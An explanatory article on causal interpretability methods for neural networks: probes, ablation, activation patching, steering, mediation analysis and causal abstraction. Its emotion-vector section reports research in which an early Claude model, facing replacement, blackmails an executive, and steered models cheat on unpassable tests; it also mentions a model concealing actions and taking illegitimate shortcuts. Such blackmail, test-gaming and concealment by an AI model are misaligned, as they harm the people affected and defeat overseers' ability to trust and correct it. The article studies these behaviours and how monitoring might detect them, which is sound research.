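Now suppose that all patients start taking a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. The data show how the treatments work for the 40% who would have had good blood pressure anyway. Nobody has seen how they work for the other 60% once the drug has changed their blood pressure. Treatment A might therefore work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of all patients, and B for anywhere between 20% and 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit all the data on both treatments but lead to different choices:

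| | A works for | B works for | AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions, both models | 60% | 40% | A |
| With the second drug, first model | 80% | 20% | A |
| With the second drug, second model | 40% | 80% | B |

An observer can rule out B only if the lowest possible success rate for A is higher than the highest possible rate for B. In symbols, with z standing for good blood pressure, the condition is

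P_A(z, success) > P_B(z, success) + 1 − P_B(z).

Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer cannot predict the AI's choice. If more than two thirds of the patients already had good blood pressure and the treatments worked equally well within each group, the condition would hold, and the observer could be sure the AI would choose A. Predictions are safer when the new conditions were already common in the old environment.

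Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decisions. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't determine from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its own decisions to be fair or harmful.

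These limits are compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem because the two results rely on different evidence. The medical AI's observer has watched it under one set of conditions. In the lorry example, the observer sees the agent's choices under every permitted change, knows how utility depends on the circumstances, and assumes that the agent chooses well each time. If the medical AI's observer could also watch it treat patients on the second drug, the AI's choice would rule out one of the two models.

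However, an observer with all the evidence that the 2024 theorem requires has already seen the behaviour they wanted to predict. The recovered model would be useful mainly for predicting how the agent would pursue other goals, provided the agent was equally competent at them. Most real observers have seen an agent under some changes but not others. Richens and Everitt expect that a smaller set of changes would reveal part of the causal model.

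### Does the agent use the model?

The theorems show that an observer can calculate a model from an agent's policy, but not that the agent contains anything resembling the model or consults one when choosing. The agent in the lorry example could be a long table that lists a road for every possible change and every value of q, to two decimal places. The observer could recover the 80% chance of a flood from the table, although that number appears nowhere in it and the agent never calculates it. Whoever wrote the table must have known the chance of a flood or found the right choices by trial and error.

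Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show whether an agent plans with its model or what it knows in a deeper sense. They add that a neural network's activations must encode the model, because the network's policy depends on them. But the activations on any one input may not contain the whole model. The algorithm reconstructs the model from many queries, each of which reveals only one choice, so the model may be spread across the agent's answers. Finding a usable model inside a network requires experiments on the activations themselves.

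Real systems also differ from the agents in the theorems. A language model may know how likely an event is but plan badly, or lose track of a goal with 100 steps. The models that measured blocks had the relevant skill but didn't fully use it when they also had to build a tower. Estimates based on behaviour can therefore understate what a system knows. A system may also be wrong about its environment. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent chooses nearly as well as possible given its beliefs, the same algorithm recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true.

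An observer also can't easily check that an agent's regret is low. Near the point where the agent switches decisions, even a perfect agent achieves its goal only about half the time, and so does one that tosses a coin. To tell them apart by their success rates, the observer would need to know the best possible rate, which depends on the probabilities the observer is trying to find.

The experiments used small simulated environments, with two hidden variables in the 2024 paper and 20 states in the 2025 paper. Nayebi suggests testing the most advanced AI agents with the bets against lotteries, because that method doesn't require assumptions about how the environment changes over time. For example, one could ask a coding model to choose between winning a prize if its program works and entering a lottery for the same prize. If it prefers betting on the program to a lottery with a 60% chance of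 winning, but prefers a 70% lottery to the program, it estimates the chance that the program works at between 60% and 70%.

A second kind of choice could test whether this estimate guides anything besides bets. Suppose the model gets 10 points for delivering a working program and none for a faulty one, and can spend points on a check that guarantees the program will work. The most it should spend is somewhere between 3 and 4 points. If it would spend 8, or refuses to spend 1, then either the two choices depend on different estimates or the model isn't trying to maximise its points.

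## When does information found inside a network affect what it does?

An artificial neural network is already a structural causal model (SCM), because each activation is determined by an equation from earlier activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can read these equations, set any activation to any value, and run the same input again with nothing else changed. But the equations alone explain little, because a large language model has billions of parameters and none of them has a label such as "belief" or "plan".

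Researchers often look for such states with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and predicts that a property is present if the total exceeds a threshold. Even an accurate probe does not show whether the information it finds affects the network's output, a limitation shared by the probes of Chen and colleagues.

### Information without influence

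Suppose that a small, invented network decides whether to refuse a request. X is 1 if the request is dangerous and 0 if it is harmless. A and M are hidden units, Y is a refusal score, and the network refuses if Y is above 5:

- A = X
- M = 1 + 2X
- Y = X + 2M + XM

The graph has arrows from X to A, M and Y, and from M to Y. No arrow leaves A. A harmless request gives M = 1 and Y = 2, and a dangerous one gives M = 3 and Y = 1 + 6 + 3 = 10.

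A probe on A would identify dangerous requests perfectly, and so would a probe on M. But setting A to another value never changes the refusal score, whereas setting M does. A predicts refusal only because danger causes both. (Researchers who decode brain scans face the same problem.)

A probe's accuracy may also reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang tested this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to identify which of 45 parts of speech a word was from ELMo's activations. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained new probes to predict these tags, which a probe can do only by memorising the tag for each word.

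| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe was almost as accurate on random tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The control also changed a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but the gap between real and random tags was larger on the second, at 31.4 points.

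*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this control's assumption that activations can't contain information about random tags. Activations that identify a word also determine its tag, so success on the random task depends partly on the activations. In any case, the control can't show whether the network uses the information a probe finds, so a probe on the unit A could easily pass it.

### Removing what a probe finds

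In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and measured how much this worsened its predictions. They first trained a linear probe to detect a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final activations. They then erased the directions that the probe relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common answer. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

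BERT could see the word it had to predict in these tests, so it was right about 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | BERT's accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
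| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could accurately identify where phrases start, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, and accuracy recovered when the researchers supplied the correct parts of speech and retrained the last step. This is good evidence that BERT's predictions depend on part-of-speech information.

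The result for grammatical dependencies is much less clear. Removing them meant erasing 738 directions, nearly all of those in BERT's activations, and erasing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, but six is too few to establish a general rule.

Later work found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can read from a network's activations and what affects its answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations for a patch of the image that contained an object affected the network's answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from these activations, but changing them no longer affected the answer.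 This makes sense if each patch contributes one object to a total that the network works out elsewhere, because a patch can then affect the count without containing it.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in a language model told to lie or tell the truth. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features closest to the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that affected the model's behaviour. The researchers identified substantially more of the influential features when they also considered how the features activated, but they still needed interventions to find out which features were influential.

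A network can also contain information that doesn't appear in the output the user sees. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares what a probe reads from a model with the model's own answer to the same question, such as whether one event causes another. It concludes that models can represent the direction of causation even when their yes-or-no answers don't express it.

### Four ways to intervene

Amnesic probing is a form of ablation, which removes a component or a direction and measures the change in output. If a researcher set M to 0 on a dangerous request in the invented network, the refusal score would fall from 10 to 1, so the network would answer instead of refusing.

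Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, takes the replacement value from another input. The researcher runs a harmless request, records M = 1, then runs the dangerous request with M fixed at 1. The score is now 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the network again answers. Because M still does everything it would normally do on a harmless request, patching isolates the difference between the two inputs. Researchers can also coordinate many such replacements to test a hypothesis about a whole algorithm.

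Patching can provide labels for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to tell which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when patched. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so position was a confounder. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than these controls, so they had learned more than position.

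Steering adds a chosen amount to an activation, or a vector to a group of activations. Adding 2 to M on a harmless request raises the refusal score from 2 to 6, and the network refuses. This shows that a higher M can produce refusal, but not that M normally produces it, since an unrelated change to the activations might have the same effect.

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect passes through a particular component. Let M(x) be the value of M when X = x, and Y(x, m) the refusal score when X = x and M = m. Then:

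- Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 10 − 2 = 8
- Direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 4 − 2 = 2
- Indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 6 − 2 = 4

We find the direct effect by making the request dangerous while holding M at its harmless value, and the indirect effect by keeping the request harmless while setting M to its dangerous value. These effects add up to 6 instead of 8 because the term XM contributes the remaining 2 only when X and M change together.

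An indirect effect is hard to measure in medicine because it depends on what would have happened inside the same patient under a different treatment. With a network, a researcher can record M(1), the mediator's value under one input, and insert it into a run on a different input.

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Probe | Do the activations contain information about the property? |
| Ablation | Does the output depend on this component? |
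| Activation patching | Does the difference between two inputs affect the output through this component? |
| Steering | Can pushing the activations in this direction change the output? |
| Mediation analysis | How much of the input's effect passes through this component? |

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used both probes and steering on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" or "desperate", without naming the emotion. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed directions along which activations varied a lot in emotionally neutral text, which left one vector per emotion. The probe reading for a new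 text is how far its activations point along that vector.

The researchers first compared these readings with the model's preferences. They had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74). Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, also found a correlation between emotion vectors and preferences in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

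Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model on half of the activities and left the other half unsteered for comparison. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points raises an activity's chance of winning an even matchup from 50% to about 77%. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation between each emotion's probe and the ratings (r = 0.85).

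The correlation was about equally strong in all the layers they tested, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones. Probing alone would not have singled out the middle layers.

The steering in this experiment was very strong, at half the typical size of the model's activations. When the researchers steered equally hard with "blissful" and asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people, it wrote about spreading happiness and didn't mention fraud. Some of the change in ratings may therefore have come from the model losing track of what the activity was.

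The experiments on blackmail used a tenth of that strength or less in the main comparison. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. The early version blackmailed the executive at these rates:

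| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Without steering, the "desperate" vector was also more active on versions of the prompt that led to more blackmail, though there were only six versions. On seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it.

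Several comparisons help rule out simpler explanations. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. Steering in opposite directions along the same vector had opposite effects, which would be surprising if any disturbance caused blackmail. Steered models also didn't report events from the training stories when someone asked what had just happened. Random vectors of the same length would be another useful baseline.

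The conclusion also depends on which outcome is measured. Strong steering towards "angry" reduced blackmail, but only because the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as a threat.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions and stress that they don't imply feelings. The vectors respond to the emotion relevant to the current passage, whether that emotion belongs to the assistant, the user or a fictional character. The researchers found no lasting emotional state. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that even the functional comparison is incomplete, because emotions in animals also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions.

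### Desperation or a lack of options?

Stories about desperate people are usually also about people with few options, so a vector made from such stories may represent both. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the model may mainly represent its situation, and that the emotion vectors are a proxy for this. If the "desperate" vector points partly in the direction that represents having few options, steering along it changes both representations, so the experiment can't show which one affects the model's behavior.

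As evidence, Peiris notes that steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more on the programming tasks without making it sound desperate. This evidence is fairly weak, since a desperate person can also write calm code. Peiris also discusses Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. Its "desperate" reading rose while it was failing at a task and fell once it found a shortcut, even an illegitimate one, which both explanations predict.

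Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to analyse cases where Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Peiris proposes taking emotion readings in the same cases. If the emotion readings were flat while features for concealment were active, monitoring emotions would miss an important kind of misbehaviour. However, this comparison wouldn't show what causes blackmail or cheating.

Another proposal is to check whether features for cheating become active before "desperate" or at the same time. If they do, Peiris would regard desperation as a correlate of cheating rather than a cause. But timing can't settle this, because having few options might cause desperation, which might then cause cheating. In that case, desperation would come after its own cause and still be a cause of cheating.

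Mediation analysis would be more informative. Researchers could give the model an impossible task while holding its activation along the "desperate" vector at the level recorded on an easier task. If cheating still rose as much as before, the impossible task would be causing the increase through other paths. If cheating no longer rose, researchers would still have to separate the effect of the vector's emotional part from that of the part that represents having few options.

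### How interventions mislead

An intervention can put a network in a state that no real input produces. In the invented network, M is always 1 or 3. If a researcher adds 10 to M, the output could be affected by a unit that switches on only when M exceeds 5, and so stays off for every real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution. The shift is sometimes harmless, but it can activate hidden pathways that produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason.

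Steering more weakly or patching in values from real inputs reduces the risk. *Causal Tongue-Tie*, for example, pairs questions, such as whether A causes B and whether B causes A, and swaps only the amount of activation along one direction between them. But normal values can still form an abnormal combination. M = 3 is an ordinary value, but it never occurs with a harmless request unless someone sets it.

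Other components can also compensate for the one a researcher removes. Suppose the invented network has a backup unit, B, which equals the larger of 3X − M and 0, and adds 3B to the refusal score. On real requests B is always 0. If a researcher sets M to 0 on a dangerous request, B rises to 3 and the score stays at 10. The ablation makes M look irrelevant, although M produced most of the score before the intervention. Something similar happens in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. When researchers remove the attention heads that normally copy a name into the answer, other heads start to copy it.

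The usual remedy is to hold the other components at their normal values during the ablation. With B fixed at 0, removing M lowers the score to 1, as it should. But in a large network, researchers rarely know which components will compensate. They can freeze everything after the ablated component, but this also blocks its legitimate effects through later components and creates more combinations of activations that never occur naturally.

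The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the original value. Without the backup unit, and with half of all requests dangerous, the possibilities for a dangerous request are:

| Replacement for M | Refusal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None (M = 3) | 10 | Refuse |
| Average over all requests (M = 2) | 7 | Refuse |
| Value on a harmless request (M = 1) | 4 | Answer |
| Zero | 1 | Answer |

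A researcher who used the average would conclude that the decision doesn't depend on M, and one who used either of the other replacements would conclude that it does. The size of the effect also depends on the direction of the patch, even with the same pair of requests. Giving the harmless request the dangerous request's value of M raises the score by 4, but giving the dangerous request the harmless request's value lowers it by 6.

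Reporting results for several baselines shows that they depend on the choice of baseline, but doesn't remove that dependence. When the question is about danger, the most relevant baseline is a harmless request that is otherwise as similar as possible to the dangerous one. If the dangerous request is also longer or ruder, patching transfers those differences too, and the researcher may mistake a response to rudeness for a response to danger.

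## How can one test which algorithm a network carries out?

An interchange intervention on one unit can show that the unit affects the output, but not which procedure the network follows, because many procedures could use the same unit. To test a procedure, researchers write it as a small structural causal model (SCM), use the SCM to predict the results of many interchange interventions, and perform those interventions on the network. If the predictions hold, the SCM is a causal abstraction of the network.

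### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network receives three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. It might first compute S = a + b and then add c, or it might start with b + c or a + c. All three procedures give the right total for every input, so one can't tell from the network's ordinary outputs which procedure it uses.

A researcher suspects that a group of units holds S. They run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and get 6, then on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and get 15. Finally, they run the base input again, but set those units to their activations from the source input. If the units hold S, the network should now add 9 and 3 and output 12.

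An output of 12 would rule out several alternatives. If the units held only a, the network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it made no use of them, the output would still be 6. But 12 is no evidence for a + b over the other two partial sums. If the units held b + c, the network would add 11 to the base input's 1 and also output 12. Every number in the source is 3 higher than in the base, so replacing any two of them raises the total by 6. A less regular source, such as (4, 6, 9), separates the hypotheses:

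| What the units hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

### What counts as an abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general definition, which involves a high-level causal model (here the equations S = a + b and total = S + c), a low-level causal model (the network) and an alignment between them. The alignment assigns each high-level variable a group of units and a rule for translating the group's activations into a value of the variable. The groups don't overlap, and some units may belong to none.

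Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions in the same way. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that the alignment can translate. One can change the network and translate the result, or translate the change and run the algorithm, and both routes have to lead to the same place.

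A variable may need a group of units because no single unit holds it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and the obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. In their hand-built network, the objects are numbers, and two units handle the first pair:

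P = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and Q = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

Units P and Q are both 0 if the numbers are equal, and one of them is positive if they differ. Suppose the first pair is (1, 1) in the base input and (0, 1) in the source. P is 0 in both, so moving P alone changes nothing. A researcher who tested only P might conclude that the network doesn't check the first pair. Moving P and Q together turns "match" into "no match", and the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

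### Scoring a partial match

Trained networks rarely fit an algorithm exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If the base and the source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and the score is the network's ordinary accuracy.

A network can answer every input correctly and still fail to match the algorithm on some swaps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that takes two true-or-false inputs and answers correctly in all four cases. The four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and the algorithm has two variables to swap, so there are 32 possible swaps. The network and the algorithm disagree on six of them, so the score is 26/32, or 81.25%. The paper also describes training networks to match an algorithm under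 such swaps, which is a way to build in a procedure instead of discovering one.

The score depends on which swaps the researcher tries. Suppose the adding network computes b + c first, and the researcher tests the hypothesis a + b on the units that hold b + c. The prediction is right only when a − c is the same in the base and the source. With numbers drawn at random from 0 to 9, the wrong hypothesis scores 6.7%. With only 0 and 1 it scores 37.5%, and with sources like (4, 5, 6) it scores 100%. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate. The most useful ones are those for which the plausible hypotheses predict different outputs.

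An average score can also hide the fact that an algorithm explains part of a network's behaviour well. For example, a network might follow the algorithm on 70 of 100 inputs and have memorised the answers to the rest. If swaps work only when both inputs are among the 70, the score is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which is low for an algorithm that describes most of what the network does. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) addresses this by testing every ordered pair in a sample of inputs and sorting the inputs into groups within which nearly all swaps succeed. Its threshold is 98%, to allow for a little noise in the activations. Researchers can then examine what the inputs in a group have in common, and look at the inputs that don't fit in any group.

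### Directions instead of units

Networks that learn from data usually spread information over many units, and each unit takes part in storing several things. In that case no group of units may correspond to S, even if the network does compute it. Suppose that one layer of the adding network has two units, u and v, which mix S with c:

u = 0.6S + 0.8c and v = −0.8S + 0.6c.

The rest of the network recovers S and c from these and adds them. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 6, 9), the hypothesis predicts an output of 13, but no choice of units gives it:

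| What the researcher moves | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2 | −0.6 | 6 |
| u | 13.2 | −0.6 | 18.6 |
| v | 4.2 | −2.6 | 6.4 |
| Both units | 13.2 | −2.6 | 19 |
| The direction 0.6u − 0.8v | 8.4 | −6.2 | 13 |

The combination 0.6u − 0.8v equals S. Changing this combination from 3 to 10 while keeping the perpendicular combination fixed gives the activations that the network would have on the input (4, 6, 3).

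Here we know the right direction because we made up the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) finds it by distributed alignment search, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates. Let h be a layer's activations and R a rotation. The intervention is

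h_new = R⁻¹[ keep(R·h_base) + swap(R·h_source) ],

where "swap" selects the coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable and "keep" selects all the others. The search goes as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer and the number of coordinates to swap.
2. Draw many pairs of base and source inputs, and calculate what the algorithm would output after each swap.
3. Start with an arbitrary rotation, perform the swaps in the network, and adjust the rotation little by little to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
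4. Measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that the search didn't use.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses the method to study how language models handle pronouns, notes that the standard version requires researchers to find the number of coordinates by trial and error. Swapping too few moves only part of the variable, while swapping too many also moves other information. The second problem appears in the table's fourth row, where moving both units produces the source's total.

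The first successes came from small networks. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers who trained a network on the task with two pairs of objects couldn't match the obvious algorithm to groups of its units, but could do so after rotating the activations of a hidden layer. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues asked the language model Alpaca whether a price lay between two bounds. The algorithm they found checks each bound separately and then combines the two results. For example, if the price is $3.50 and the bounds are $2 and $3, the price passes the lower-bound check but fails the upper-bound check, so the answer is "no". If a researcher replaces the result of the upper-bound check with the result from a prompt where the price passed, the answer should become "yes", although the price in the text is still too high.

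### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A rotation is a simple map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows much more complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof makes a few further assumptions, which they consider realistic:

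- one could list the possible inputs, as one can with texts;
- different inputs always lead to different activations, in every layer;
- for every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it;
- the network is large enough to match up with the steps of the algorithm.

The adding network shows why this is possible. Suppose it first computes b + c, but the researcher's hypothesis is that it first computes a + b. Since every input produces its own pattern of activations, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the whole input and describe it in terms of a + b and c. After the swap, the description is "a + b = 10, c = 3". The map must then convert this back into activations, and it can produce those for the input (4, 6, 3), for which the network outputs 13. The output matches the prediction, but the map computed a + b, not the network.

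Sutter and colleagues checked whether such maps can be learned in practice. They used a second, invertible neural network as the flexible map. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations fitted the obvious algorithm well in the early layers of a trained network but much worse in the third layer. The flexible map fitted it almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. It also reached more than 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

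They repeated the experiment with Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which two people appear and one gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. In the algorithm, a single variable records whether the first or the second name appears again as the giver. This algorithm scored 100% with flexible maps on models with random weights, which can't do the task. A score of 100% on a trained model would therefore not be evidence that the model had learned the algorithm.

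One response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, and the results give this some support. The largest model in the study, with 410 million parameters, began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. The flexible map with the most layers scored close to 100% throughout training, while the linear map's score roughly followed the model's progress. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the restriction. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

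Networks also don't have to store information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks used a vector's direction to store each symbol's identity and the vector's length to store the symbol's place in the sequence, and no rotation separates the two. But Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

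They accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a loose enough definition almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. They are willing to say that the network carries out the algorithm in a minimal sense, because even a contrived map gives a researcher real control over the network. But they think a good explanation should go beyond the definition and predict what the network does on inputs that weren't used to find the map.

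An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this response. The flexible map scored poorly when the names in the test sentences differed from those in the training sentences. But the same kind of map did well on new sentences with familiar names, so the held-out test has to be demanding. A second safeguard is to run the whole search on an untrained copy of the network too and report both scores, much as Hewitt and Liang compared probes on real and random labels.

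### Several algorithms in one network

Simple maps don't guarantee a unique answer either. Suppose the adding network keeps a, b and c in three separate units and adds them in a single step, without computing a partial sum. If a researcher takes the units for a and b as the location of S, every swap still has the predicted result. For example, copying both values from the run on (4, 6, 9) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 4 + 6 + 3 = 13. The units for b and c work equally well as the location of b + c, as do the units for a and c for a + c. All three algorithms score 100%, and distributed alignment search could also find a single direction for each partial sum.

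Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that more than one algorithm can perfectly fit the same trained network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks, for each input, whether it alone is true. The network was small enough that they could try every set of units as the location of each intermediate variable. They tested only these two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, each in several places.

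They also worked in the opposite order, first looking for parts of the network that could do the task on their own and then interpreting those parts. Many parts could do the task perfectly, and each had several consistent interpretations.

Two explanations of one system needn't conflict if one is more detailed than the other or if they explain different behaviour. Méloux and colleagues excluded these cases by looking for explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. They discuss three possible responses. Researchers could stop asking for uniqueness and accept any explanation that lets us predict or control the network. They could also adopt stricter criteria, or require several kinds of evidence to agree.

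How much the ambiguity matters depends on the claim. All three algorithms give correct instructions for changing the adding network's output, but they conflict as accounts of the order in which the network combines its inputs. A further experiment can help distinguish these accounts. In the network with three separate units, a researcher can use a swap to change a alone and get 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the network had already merged a and b into one number at that layer, no swap there could change a without b. Because this swap succeeds, any merging must happen later.

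In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers state which explanations their experiments can't distinguish. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet. A researcher following this advice in the first experiment with (4, 5, 6) would report that the units hold the sum of two of the three inputs, and leave open which two.

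### Dormant pathways

A learned direction can also produce the right output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues raised this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). Consider a version of the adding network with three units besides the one for c:

- M = S, which the network adds to c;
- A = S, which has no effect on anything;
- D = 0 on every input, although the network would add 2D to the output if D were ever different from 0.

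The output is M + 2D + c. S is 3 for the base (1, 2, 3) and 10 for the source (4, 6, 9). Copying A alone from the source run into the base run has no effect on the output, and neither does copying D alone, which is 0 in both runs. But if the search finds the direction that combines A and D equally, a swap along that direction does change the output. A is 7 higher in the source than in the base, and the swap adds half of this difference to each unit, so A becomes 6.5 and D becomes 3.5. The output is then 3 + 7 + 3 = 13, as the hypothesis predicts.

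The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so the direction scores 100%, even on new inputs. The algorithm is correct, because the network does compute S and add c, but the location is wrong. The direction gets its information from A, which the network ignores, and its effect from D, which the network never uses. Someone who monitored this direction to predict the network's output would be watching a unit that doesn't affect it. Removing the direction wouldn't reveal the mistake. It would leave A at S/2 and push D to −S/2, so the output would be S − S + c = c, or 3 instead of 6 for the base input, just as if the network had lost S.

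Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it also covers explanations that everyone would regard as good. They also argued that the illusions observed in practice came from how the experimenters had trained and tested their directions. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.)

An idle component is harmless by itself. In the invented network, a direction that combines A and M includes A, which has no effect on the output. But a swap along that direction sets both units to 10, as a real input would, and the output changes through M, the normal route. The combination of A and D is misleading because its only effective part, D, never varies on real inputs.

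In a small network, one can check this directly by recording D on many ordinary inputs and finding that it is always 0, or by noticing that no input produces D = 3.5. In a large model, the effective part of a direction may vary a little on real inputs and much more under the swap, so the distinction becomes one of degree. The two sides agree that a high score after a swap doesn't by itself show where a network stores a variable. They disagree about how often searches go wrong in this way, which can't be determined from hand-built examples.

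### Does the algorithm hold for new inputs?

Researchers can test only a limited set of inputs when identifying a network's algorithm, but they usually want to know how the network will behave on others. Joshi and colleagues argue that many claims about the insides of language models go beyond the evidence in this way. For example, if changing certain activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, the experiment supports the claim that this change causes refusal on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that these activations are the model's only mechanism for refusing, or that the change would still work when a prompt uses a new trick to get around refusals.

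What researchers can learn about new inputs depends on how the old ones varied. In a position paper, Joshi and colleagues discuss a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some respects, and that is mathematically guaranteed to recover the concepts that vary. But if the sentiment of the texts always changes together with their topic, the method can't separate the two, and an apparent sentiment direction may fail on texts where an unhappy person writes about a happy topic. The source input (4, 5, 6) had the same defect, because all three numbers rose together. The paper offers no new experiment on how often such failures occur.

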